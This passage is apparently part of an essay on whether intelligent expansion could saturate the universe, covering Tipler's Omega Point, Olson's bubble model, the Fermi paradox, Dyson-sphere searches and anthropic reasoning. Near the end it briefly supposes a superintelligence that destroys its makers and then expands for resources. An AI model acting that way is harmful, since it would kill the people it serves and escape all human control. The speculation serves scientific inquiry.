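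The amount of matter involved is also smaller than the epoch's name suggests. In an earlier interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) said that people will saturate all the matter and energy "in our area of the universe". This is more accurate than "the universe", since the reachable region holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe. Ordinary matter makes up only about 4 or 5% of that region's contents. The rest is dark matter and dark energy, which nobody knows how to build anything from. Intelligence could therefore saturate roughly 0.2% of the observable universe's contents.

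### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler literally connects the technological singularity to a gravitational one. In his theory, knowledge grows and becomes infinite when the whole universe collapses to a point. He calls this the Omega Point, a term from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Tipler also interprets it religiously, though the physics can be judged separately. *Anyone for eternity*, in the London Review of Books, describes his expectation that the Omega Point will unite infinitely many minds, including improved versions of people alive today.

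Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, explains how life could have an infinite future in a finite time. In a closed universe, which has a finite volume, the positive energy of matter and radiation exactly balances the negative energy of gravity. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more negative, so the energy available to life can grow without limit, and life can think faster and faster. If the rate of thinking is proportional to 1 divided by the time left, each halving of the remaining time contains the same number of thoughts, and infinitely many halvings fit in before the end.

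Tipler then argues that the laws of physics require this to happen. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, gives a short version:

1. In quantum mechanics, information is never lost. Physicists call the underlying principle unitarity.
2. Hawking calculated that a black hole destroys information if it evaporates completely. The universe must therefore end before any black hole has time to do so, which means that it must recollapse.
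3. If event horizons existed during the collapse, the maximum entropy that the universe could hold would fall towards zero. But entropy cannot decrease, so there can be no event horizons.
4. A collapse without event horizons is infinitely unlikely to happen by chance. Something has to steer it, in an infinite number of separate steps.
5. Only intelligent life could do the steering, so life must survive to the end.

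Life would steer the universe by making it collapse unevenly, so that light could travel all the way around it in one direction and then in another, and life would have to be everywhere to do this. A review at Internet Infidels lists a universe full of life among the theory's basic ingredients. Tipler's 1994 book, *The Physics of Immortality*, only explored what would follow if life survived, but he later told Horgan, in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that he could prove the theory from known physical laws.

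The proof is much weaker than that. Its second step fails if information escapes from black holes as they evaporate, which many physicists now expect. Hawking reportedly changed his mind, but *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) maintains that his original argument is valid. The last steps also assume that the known laws hold up to the end. If those laws contradict each other near a singularity unless life is present, it is more likely that one of them stops working there than that life must be present.

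The infinite future depends on this assumption too. Most physicists expect general relativity to fail about 10^-43 seconds before a final singularity. From ten billion years before the end until that moment, the remaining time would halve only about 200 times, so the number of thoughts would be finite.

Soon after Tipler's book appeared, G. F. R. Ellis reviewed it in *Nature* (1994) and, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), called it a "masterpiece of pseudoscience". Ćirković considers the review sometimes unwarranted, although he finds the book's religious language mostly funny or absurd. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković's guide to research on the far future of the universe, lists *Life at the End of the Universe?* (1994), in which Ellis and D. H. Coule criticize Tipler's 1992 paper on the fate of life in universes that undergo inflation.

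The discovery in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating damaged Tipler's theory more than the reviews did. His theory requires the universe to collapse and to have no horizons, but if dark energy is constant, the universe expands forever and has a cosmic event horizon. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (1999) concluded that in such a universe, the distant objects now visible will disappear from view over about the same period that stars keep burning. A few years later, Ćirković called a recollapse "highly unlikely". Tipler acknowledged that if the acceleration continued forever, intelligent life would eventually die out and his theory would be false.

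Tipler replied that the acceleration of the universe's expansion will stop. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* (2000), he and his colleagues argued that the cause of the acceleration must be a form of dark energy that changes over time, since a cosmological constant would prevent the universe from recollapsing. By 2007 he accepted that dark energy looked like a cosmological constant, and he proposed that life would cancel it.

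Tipler's mechanism starts with the Higgs field, which fills space and gives particles their mass. By his figures, the field contributes a negative energy equivalent to 10^26 grams per cubic centimetre. A positive cosmological constant cancels nearly all of this, and the remainder is the observed dark energy, about 10^-29 grams per cubic centimetre. He claims the remainder exists because the universe has more matter than antimatter. Future civilizations would annihilate matter for fuel, since this releases all of its energy, while fusing hydrogen releases only 0.7%. The dark energy would disappear along with the matter, and the universe would eventually recollapse.

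The matter has to disappear everywhere, including regions nobody from Earth could ever reach. Tipler therefore concludes that other intelligent species must exist, each roughly 10 billion light-years from the next. He infers their existence solely because his theory requires it.

He acknowledges that most cosmologists reject his account of how the excess of matter arose. The cancellation would also have to be accurate to about one part in 10^55, and physicists know of no reason why the amount of matter should control what is left over. Without that connection, the acceleration equation implies that turning all the ordinary matter in the universe into radiation today would reduce the acceleration by only about 5%, and even this effect would fade.

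If dark energy is fading by itself, as some recent measurements tentatively suggest, the universe could conceivably recollapse. That would restore one of Tipler's premises, but the objections about black holes and the final moments would remain.

### Civilizations as bubbles

Olson's model is a better guide to what expansion might do to the universe, because it uses the standard history of the cosmos and does not require life to succeed. He compares expanding civilizations to bubbles in boiling water, which appear at random, grow and merge until all the liquid has turned to steam. Cosmologists already had equations for a similar process in the early universe, when bubbles of a new state of the vacuum may have spread through the old one.

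In the model, self-replicating craft can sustain a large fraction of the speed of light over cosmic distances. Civilizations that use them appear at random places and expand in all directions until they meet a rival. A region becomes saturated some time after the first craft pass through, when the civilization has taken over all the usable matter there. The civilization then burns this matter, turning it into radiation.

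In the simplest version, in which all civilizations expand at the same speed and saturation is immediate, the fraction of space still unsaturated at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′)·V(t′, t) dt′)

The integral runs over all earlier times t′. The rate f(t′) is the number of expanding civilizations that appear per unit of volume and time, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them would have filled by time t if it had met no rivals:

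V(t′, t) = (4π/3)·(∫ v dt″/a(t″))³

This is the volume of a sphere whose radius is the comoving distance that craft with speed v cover between t′ and t.

The integral in the first formula is the average number of bubbles that would cover a random point if they passed freely through each other. If that average is n, the chance that no bubble covers the point is exp(−n), which is 37% for n = 1 and 14% for n = 2. This accounts for overlaps without tracking where the bubbles collide. When civilizations expand at different speeds, the formula would wrongly include fast bubbles growing out of slow ones that had already surrounded them, so Olson solves a more complicated set of equations by computer.

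Later papers keep this core. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) treats the speed of expansion and the rate of appearance as the two essential unknowns. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) applies the same approach to separate galaxies instead of continuous space.

Olson ties the rate of appearance to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, on the assumption that intelligence takes about that long to evolve. Hardly any civilizations then appear until the universe is about 7.5 billion years old. His default case uses these values:

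| Quantity | Default value |
|---|---|
| Speed of expansion | 50% of light speed |
| Delay before a region is saturated | 100 million years |
| Share of all matter that civilizations can use | 2.5% |
| Time to burn half of the usable matter | 10 billion years |
| New expanding civilizations at present | 1 per 100 cubic gigalight-years per billion years |

A cubic gigalight-year is a cube with sides a billion light-years long. Olson's text gives the last value as one appearance per "100 billion cubic light years", which is too small a volume by a factor of 10^18. A cube of that volume would be about 4,600 light-years across and fit inside the Milky Way. The volume in his equations contains about 100 million galaxies, so these civilizations are extremely rare.

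Even so, they have saturated about 88% of the universe by the present day. Olson chose the default values for convenience and does not call them the most probable. A lower rate or a later start would leave most of the universe empty today.

In the default case, a civilization that appears now ends up with 0.31 cubic gigalight-years on average, or about 330,000 galaxies. As a sphere, that territory would be more than 0.8 billion light-years across, large enough to count as cosmological. The earliest civilizations get several hundred times as much. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) points out that the model of growing spheres becomes less reliable when expanders are common enough to confine each other to much smaller territories, because matter is too unevenly spread on those scales.

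### More radiation, almost the same expansion

Civilizations that saturated the universe would control its matter, and they would change the universe itself by burning that matter. Olson compares a tame case, in which they can use 1% of all matter and burn half of it in 10 billion years, with an aggressive one, in which they can use 5% and burn half in a billion years. He reports that the entropy of the universe's radiation rises by one order of magnitude in the tame case and by nearly three in the aggressive one.

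The upper figure looks too high. By Olson's own values for today's matter and radiation, turning 5% of the matter into radiation would raise the radiation's energy about 500-fold. Entropy grows only as the ¾ power of energy, so it would rise about 100-fold, or two orders of magnitude. Even so, if the new radiation spread out and settled to a single temperature, the background of space would warm from about 3 K to somewhat over 10 K.

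The spread would barely change the expansion of the universe. It would alter the size of space by at most one part in 100,000 to one part in 1,000, depending on the case. In the default case the difference is about one part in 10,000, so a galaxy that would have been 10 billion light-years away would be a million light-years closer. The expansion rate would return to normal as dark energy takes over, but space would remain slightly smaller permanently.

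The two results are so different because there is very little radiation to begin with. By Olson's figures, it makes up 0.003% of the energy in the universe today. Even in the aggressive case, this would rise to less than 2%, so dark energy and dark matter would still determine the expansion. Olson finds it tempting to regard the spread of life as a literal phase transition of the universe. The comparison fits the geometry and the radiation well, but most of what the universe contains would not change.

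Radiation also holds only a small part of the universe's entropy, far less than giant black holes do. Olson adds that the slight slowing of the expansion would enlarge the cosmic event horizon by about one part in 1,000 in the aggressive case. If physicists are right to assign entropy to that horizon, its entropy would increase by more than the entropy of all the black holes inside it.

### Whether anyone could burn that much matter

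All these effects depend on turning matter into radiation, which Olson calls the least conservative technology in his model. Dark matter is probably unusable, so the 2.5% in the default case has to come from ordinary matter. That is about a sixth of all ordinary matter, and stars contain less than a tenth of the total. Civilizations would have to collect most of their fuel from thin gas, much of it between the galaxies.

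They would then need a way to release the energy. Olson suggests feeding the gas to microscopic black holes, which would emit its energy as Hawking radiation. By Hawking's simplest formula, a black hole of a million tonnes would emit about 360 trillion watts, some 18 times as much as humanity uses. But it would be more than 500 times narrower than a proton, and its owners would have to push about four grams of matter into it every second against the outgoing radiation. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole. Olson also calls his estimates of how much matter life could burn, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses at this stage".

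Less speculative methods would also work, though not as well. Stars already run on fusion. Matter that spirals into a large black hole gives off roughly a tenth of its mass as radiation before it falls in, which is how quasars shine. The table uses Olson's values to give rough estimates for the default case, assuming that civilizations burn all usable matter at today's densities.

| Method | Share of mass released | Radiation energy multiplied by | Radiation entropy multiplied by |
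|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 0.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Matter spiralling into large black holes | 10% | 27 | 12 |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 265 | 66 |

So radiation could rise greatly without complete conversion, but the effect on the expansion shrinks in proportion to the energy released. With fusion alone, the default change of one part in 10,000 would fall to less than one part in a million.

Civilizations might also store their matter for a colder era, as Sandberg and colleagues propose, instead of burning it quickly. They could then hold every galaxy within reach for billions of years without adding noticeably to the radiation. Olson points out that his model still works if the rate of burning is zero. It then describes a universe full of life that contains the same amounts of matter and radiation as a lifeless one and expands in the same way.

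### Why the date of takeoff makes no difference

The length of a takeoff hardly affects the result in Olson's default case, where the shortest time that matters is 100 million years. If the takeoff lasted a thousand years instead of a day, the edge of the civilization's territory would be about 500 light-years further back. That is roughly one part in a million of the final radius, which is about 420 million light-years. Even a million-year takeoff would reduce the radius by only about 0.1%.

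The universe would not change on the date of the singularity. A computer that becomes far more intelligent than people has the same mass as before, and the equations that describe the universe contain no term for intelligence. If the machines then built a complete Dyson swarm, they would change the light of one star among more than 10^15 in the smallest region that counts as cosmological.

A civilization that left Earth today at half the speed of light would take 250 million years to fill a region 0.25 billion light-years across. In Olson's default case, it would take another 100 million years to saturate the edge of that region and 10 billion more to burn half of the usable matter there. In the Kurzweil Library's chapter, the singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads through the universe only in the sixth. Even in Tipler's theory, machines surpass human intelligence billions of years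 before the universe collapses.

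## What astronomical searches show

If machines from Earth could fill a large part of the universe within a few billion years, machines from an older planet could have done so already. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, puts the average age of the Milky Way's rocky planets at about 7 billion years, which would give a typical civilization elsewhere a head start of 2.5 billion years. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?", and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox.

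A lack of radio signals would be easy to explain. Crawford very optimistically supposes that a new civilization arises in the galaxy every year and lasts for 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist today, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, perhaps too far for current searches to detect. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars, and it is harder to explain why none of them took over the Earth.

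### The Hart-Tipler argument

The astrophysicist Michael Hart in 1975, and Tipler in 1980, turned this absence into an argument:

1. If any civilization in the Milky Way had launched self-replicating probes, the probes would have had time to cross the galaxy many times over.
2. They would have reached the solar system and used its material.
3. They have not done so.
4. So nobody in the galaxy has launched such probes.
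5. An advanced civilization would have launched them, so there has never been another one here.

The third step is secure for the Earth, because life here has an unbroken history of its own. It is much less secure for the rest of the solar system, where a dormant probe on an asteroid could easily have gone unnoticed. Crawford suggests searching lunar soil for microscopic specks of unusual alloys. Any civilization that worked in space would produce such debris, and some of it would drift between the stars even if its makers never left their own planetary system.

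The fifth step is the weakest, since a civilization might have the technology and choose not to use it, for instance because it fears runaway replicators, as Sagan and Newman did. Critics have also attacked the second step. In some simulations, many colonies never send out ships of their own, so settlement leaves large gaps, and the Earth could be in one. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping replies that gaps are more likely when settlers look for pleasant planets than when machines can use almost any rock.

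### From one galaxy to the universe

Armstrong and Sandberg extended the argument to other galaxies by running their travel equations backwards. The table gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now.

| Probes left | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1 million | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 16.7 million |
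| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

These figures make it much less likely that advanced life is common but the Milky Way happens to have none. Civilizations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. For that explanation to be true, none of those galaxies can have had a civilization that expanded and chose to come here.

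Tipler had suggested in 1980 that most of the universe should be full by now, but he never did the calculation with the expansion of space included. Olson did it in 2015, and Kipping has since reduced it to three inputs: how often expanders arise in each galaxy, how fast they travel, and how early the first could have started. A galaxy counts as full once it can no longer produce observers like us. The full share of the universe is then

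f = 1 − exp(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which expanders arise per galaxy, and k depends on their speed and the earliest starting date.

To estimate when expanders could first have appeared, Kipping uses the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old and has five small planets. Rocky planets therefore existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. If evolution always takes at least the 4.5 billion years it took here, expanders could have appeared from 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. He thinks a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang is more realistic, because Kepler-444 is unlikely to be the oldest such system and the Earth is unlikely to be the fastest case.

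| Speed | Earliest expanders | Half the universe is full today if one expander has arisen in every |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies |

The change from empty to full is abrupt. Making expanders ten times as common raises the filled share of the universe from half, at kλ = 0.69, to 99.9%, at kλ = 6.9.

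Even in a universe that is 99.9% full, new civilizations can arise only in the remaining 0.1%, so all of them would find their own galaxy empty. Our empty galaxy therefore doesn't show that expanders are rarer than these thresholds. Kipping accepts that our existence in an empty galaxy, taken alone, is little evidence of how full the rest of the universe is. Telescopes can supply further evidence.

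### Looking for waste heat

A Dyson swarm at room temperature would give off its waste heat mainly at infrared wavelengths of about 10 micrometres, so a galaxy full of such swarms would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Dust heated by young stars has a similar effect, so false alarms are common.

The Ĝ survey looked for this pattern with WISE, an infrared space telescope launched in 2009. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), WISE could make out the shapes of about 100,000 galaxies. A first analysis, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), found that civilizations giving off about 100 billion times the Sun's power as waste heat are very rare in the nearby universe. The full survey was designed to detect any civilization using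 more than about a quarter of its galaxy's starlight. Olson wrote in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that no search, including this one, had demonstrated a sign of alien intelligence by 2020.

This is good evidence against civilizations that commonly fill one galaxy and stop there, but much weaker evidence against those that go on to others. If one expanding civilization arises in every million galaxies, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a galaxy where one began. Neighbouring galaxies also aren't independent samples. In Olson's default model, a civilization that starts today eventually takes about 330,000 galaxies, and earlier ones take far more, so the whole survey could fit inside a single gap between such territories.

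Other astronomers have looked for swarms around individual stars in the Milky Way. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars for excess infrared light and found seven candidates, all small red stars known as M dwarfs.

Distant galaxies probably explain several of the seven Dyson sphere candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reports radio sources 4.9, 0.4 and 5 arcseconds from candidates A, B and G on the sky (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A dusty galaxy with an active black hole can produce both radio waves and infrared light, and if it lies almost directly behind a star, the WISE telescope blurs their light together. Such alignments are rare, but the sample included 5 million stars. Circles five arcseconds in radius around that many stars cover about 30 square degrees of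 sky, so a type of galaxy that occurs once in every four square degrees would produce about seven false candidates.

*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) examined nine candidates, including later additions to the list. It found significant contamination in candidates B and C, suggestive evidence of it in A, and marginal evidence in E, F, H and J. Candidates D and I showed no obvious signs of contamination, so they remain unexplained, but that does not make them likely Dyson swarms. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues observed two candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope, whose much sharper images can separate a star from a background galaxy that appears close to it.

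### Why the fastest expanders are the hardest to see

A civilization that arises late would get little warning of a rival spreading at nearly the speed of light, because the rival would arrive soon after its light. If the rival spread at half the speed of light, the warning would last as long as the light had taken to arrive, ignoring the expansion of space.

The same point holds for all expanders together. For any starting date, light has had time to reach us from anywhere within a sphere of a certain radius. Craft travelling at speed v have had time to reach us only from within a smaller sphere, with v/c times the radius and so (v/c)³ times the volume. Expanders that are visible but have not yet arrived must have started outside the smaller sphere and inside the larger one. That region is a fraction 1 − (v/c)³ of the larger sphere's volume, which is 87.5% at half the speed of light, 27%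 at 90% and 3% at 99%.

If expanding civilizations travel very fast, we would expect the sky to look empty, either because none are within range or because those within range are not yet visible.

### Competing explanations

Robin Hanson and three co-authors built on this in 2021 with their theory of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand quickly and visibly and prevent others from arising in their territory. They assume that evolution must pass through several very unlikely steps before producing a civilization. The chance of completing n such steps by time t rises in proportion to tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most civilizations should then appear much later than ours, on planets that stay habitable for longer. They explain our early date by proposing that expanders will soon take all the space, leaving no room for latecomers. Because we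 see no expanders, they infer that expanders travel at more than half the speed of light, and they estimate that we would not meet any for hundreds of millions of years.

The theory explains why we appeared so early and why we see no sign of other civilizations, but it depends on the hard steps, which Mills and colleagues disputed in 2025. It also assumes that astronomers would have noticed expanders even at great distances. Infrared surveys have examined only nearby galaxies closely, so the estimate of how fast expanders spread is less certain than it looks. Rare expanders could still fill the universe in Kipping's model, which doesn't assume hard steps.

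The explanation that assumes the least about how civilizations behave is that they are extremely rare. In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord pointed out that estimates of how common they are multiply several very uncertain numbers, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. The result is therefore uncertain by many powers of ten, which an average does not show. Suppose the expected number of civilizations in the Milky Way could be anything from 10^-20 to 10^4, with each power of ten equally likely. The average is about 180, but there is an 83% chance that the true figure is below one, so an empty galaxy would not be surprising. Astronomers could test part of this explanation by looking for life on other planets. If they found complex life on many of them, the rare step would have to come later, between complex life and technology.

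Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that technology levels off not far above our own. He suggests that about 100,000 civilizations may exist in the Milky Way, but that they build no Dyson spheres because they can't or don't need to. He cites research suggesting that new papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, and thinks a technological singularity may not occur, or may affect the virtual world far more than the physical one.

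Corbet's own example shows that modest technology would not be enough to explain the silence. In it, self-replicating probes advance at 0.1% of light speed, which would let them cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, or 1% of its age. They stop because their makers lose interest after meeting about 100 other civilizations and begin to fear what the probes might become. Each civilization explores about 0.1% of the galaxy before giving up, so with 100,000 civilizations, an average star would still lie within the explored regions of about 100. Boredom might explain why none of them stayed here, but only if every one became bored, which Corbet calls the weakest link in his argument.

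The astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2024 that artificial intelligence may destroy civilizations before they can spread. This would explain why we don't see those civilizations, but not why we don't see their machines. A superintelligence that could wipe out its makers could presumably also build probes, and it would have the usual reasons to want resources. Olson writes that even if most aliens have given up material gain, accidents with badly designed superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

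For AI to explain the silence, it has to be dangerous enough to end a civilization but unable or unwilling to expand afterwards. It might help people fight a war or design a disease, then stop working when nobody maintained the power stations. That is possible, but it would have to happen almost every time. If AI had destroyed one civilization in every galaxy, and one in a thousand of those disasters had left an expanding machine behind, there would be about a thousand times as many expanders as it takes to fill half the universe at 10% of light speed.

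Expanders might also be hiding. Crawford and a colleague concluded in 2024 that the choice may be between "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", meaning that others either deliberately leave the Earth alone or have always been very rare. Many independent civilizations would find it hard to keep to the same rule, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that one early civilization could impose it by stationing unobtrusive probes everywhere to stop later ones from building their own. Its only aim might be to prevent rivals or rebels from taking the universe first. This explanation doesn't require civilizations to agree, but few observations could count against it. Drifting debris is one of the few traces that might reveal such a civilization.

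### What the self-indication assumption adds

The self-indication assumption is the rule that we should reason from our own existence as though we were randomly selected from all *possible* observers. If two theories are equally plausible beforehand, and one implies ten times as many observers in exactly our situation, that theory becomes ten times as likely as the other. A rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, treats us as randomly selected from the observers who *actually* exist, so a larger total does not by itself make a theory more likely.

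Olson applied the first rule in 2020. With speeds as fractions of light speed, let α be the rate at which expanders appear, and let s be the total volume and time from which light could have reached us, weighted by when civilizations were likely to arise. He began by giving every power of ten for α the same weight, which makes its probability proportional to 1/α. A higher α also implies more civilizations at our stage, so the rule multiplies this by α. The chance that no expander has arrived here is exp(−αv³s). Together these give

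P(α) = s·v³·exp(−αv³s)

The average of α is then 1/(s·v³). The expected number of visible expanders is α(1 − v³)s, so its average is 1/v³ − 1, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − v³.

| Speed of expansion | Expected number visible | Chance that at least one is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 999 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 7 | 87.5% |
| 80% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 3% |

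These results hardly depend on when planets formed or how rare civilizations might be, which Olson treats as a possible warning. The self-indication assumption can outweigh strong experimental evidence because it gives an overwhelming initial advantage to a theory that predicts enough observers. Olson calls this assumption the weakest link in his argument.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, used the same rule to estimate the top practical speed of expansion, v, and the chance, q, that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. The rule divides the prior probability of each speed by v³ and the prior probability of each value of q by q. It favors low values because slow or rare expansion leaves more empty space, which allows more civilizations like ours to exist today. Someone who initially thought top speeds of 10% and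 90% of light speed were equally likely would become 99.9% sure of the slower one.

A search that finds no expanders can undo the conclusion about speed, because slow expanders ought to be visible. If the survey would have detected every visible expander, the odds in this example would return to even. If it could detect only a tenth of them, confidence in the slower speed would still be 88%. Olson and Ord do not settle what fraction of visible expanders existing observations should have detected.

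### How far the silence counts against expansion

Silence cannot directly test whether intelligence explosions happen. One that stayed on its home planet would be invisible from here, and slower progress could produce the same probes. What the silence limits is the number of expanders, which is the rate γ at which civilizations at our stage appear, multiplied by q. In Olson and Ord's model, the chance that no expander has either arrived or come into view is

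exp(−γ·q·s)

whatever the speed of expansion. They put s at about 1,268, counting volume in cubic billions of light-years and time in billions of years.

They treat every power of ten for γ between 10^-100 and 10^10 as equally plausible beforehand. If every civilization at our stage expands, silence is likely when γ is below about 10^-3, which covers 97 of those 110 powers of ten, so the chance of silence is about 88%. If only one civilization in a million expands, the chance rises to about 94%. On these assumptions, an empty sky is very weak evidence against the idea that an intelligence explosion leads to expansion, because civilizations may be too rare for us to see.

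If civilizations like ours are common, the absence of visible expansion is much stronger evidence that few civilizations expand. Suppose one had arisen in every galaxy. If more than about one in a million had expanded at 10% of light speed, they would have filled over half the universe. At close to light speed, about one in a billion would have been enough. Almost all of them would then have to stop somewhere between advanced technology and expansion, but astronomers could not tell from the absence alone whether the cause was extinction, engineering or lack of interest.

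The self-indication assumption leads to a similar conclusion without that belief. It favours a q of one in a million over a q of 1, meaning certain expansion, by a million to one. In Olson and Ord's model, no survey of the sky changes these odds. Only a successful launch from Earth would cancel them.
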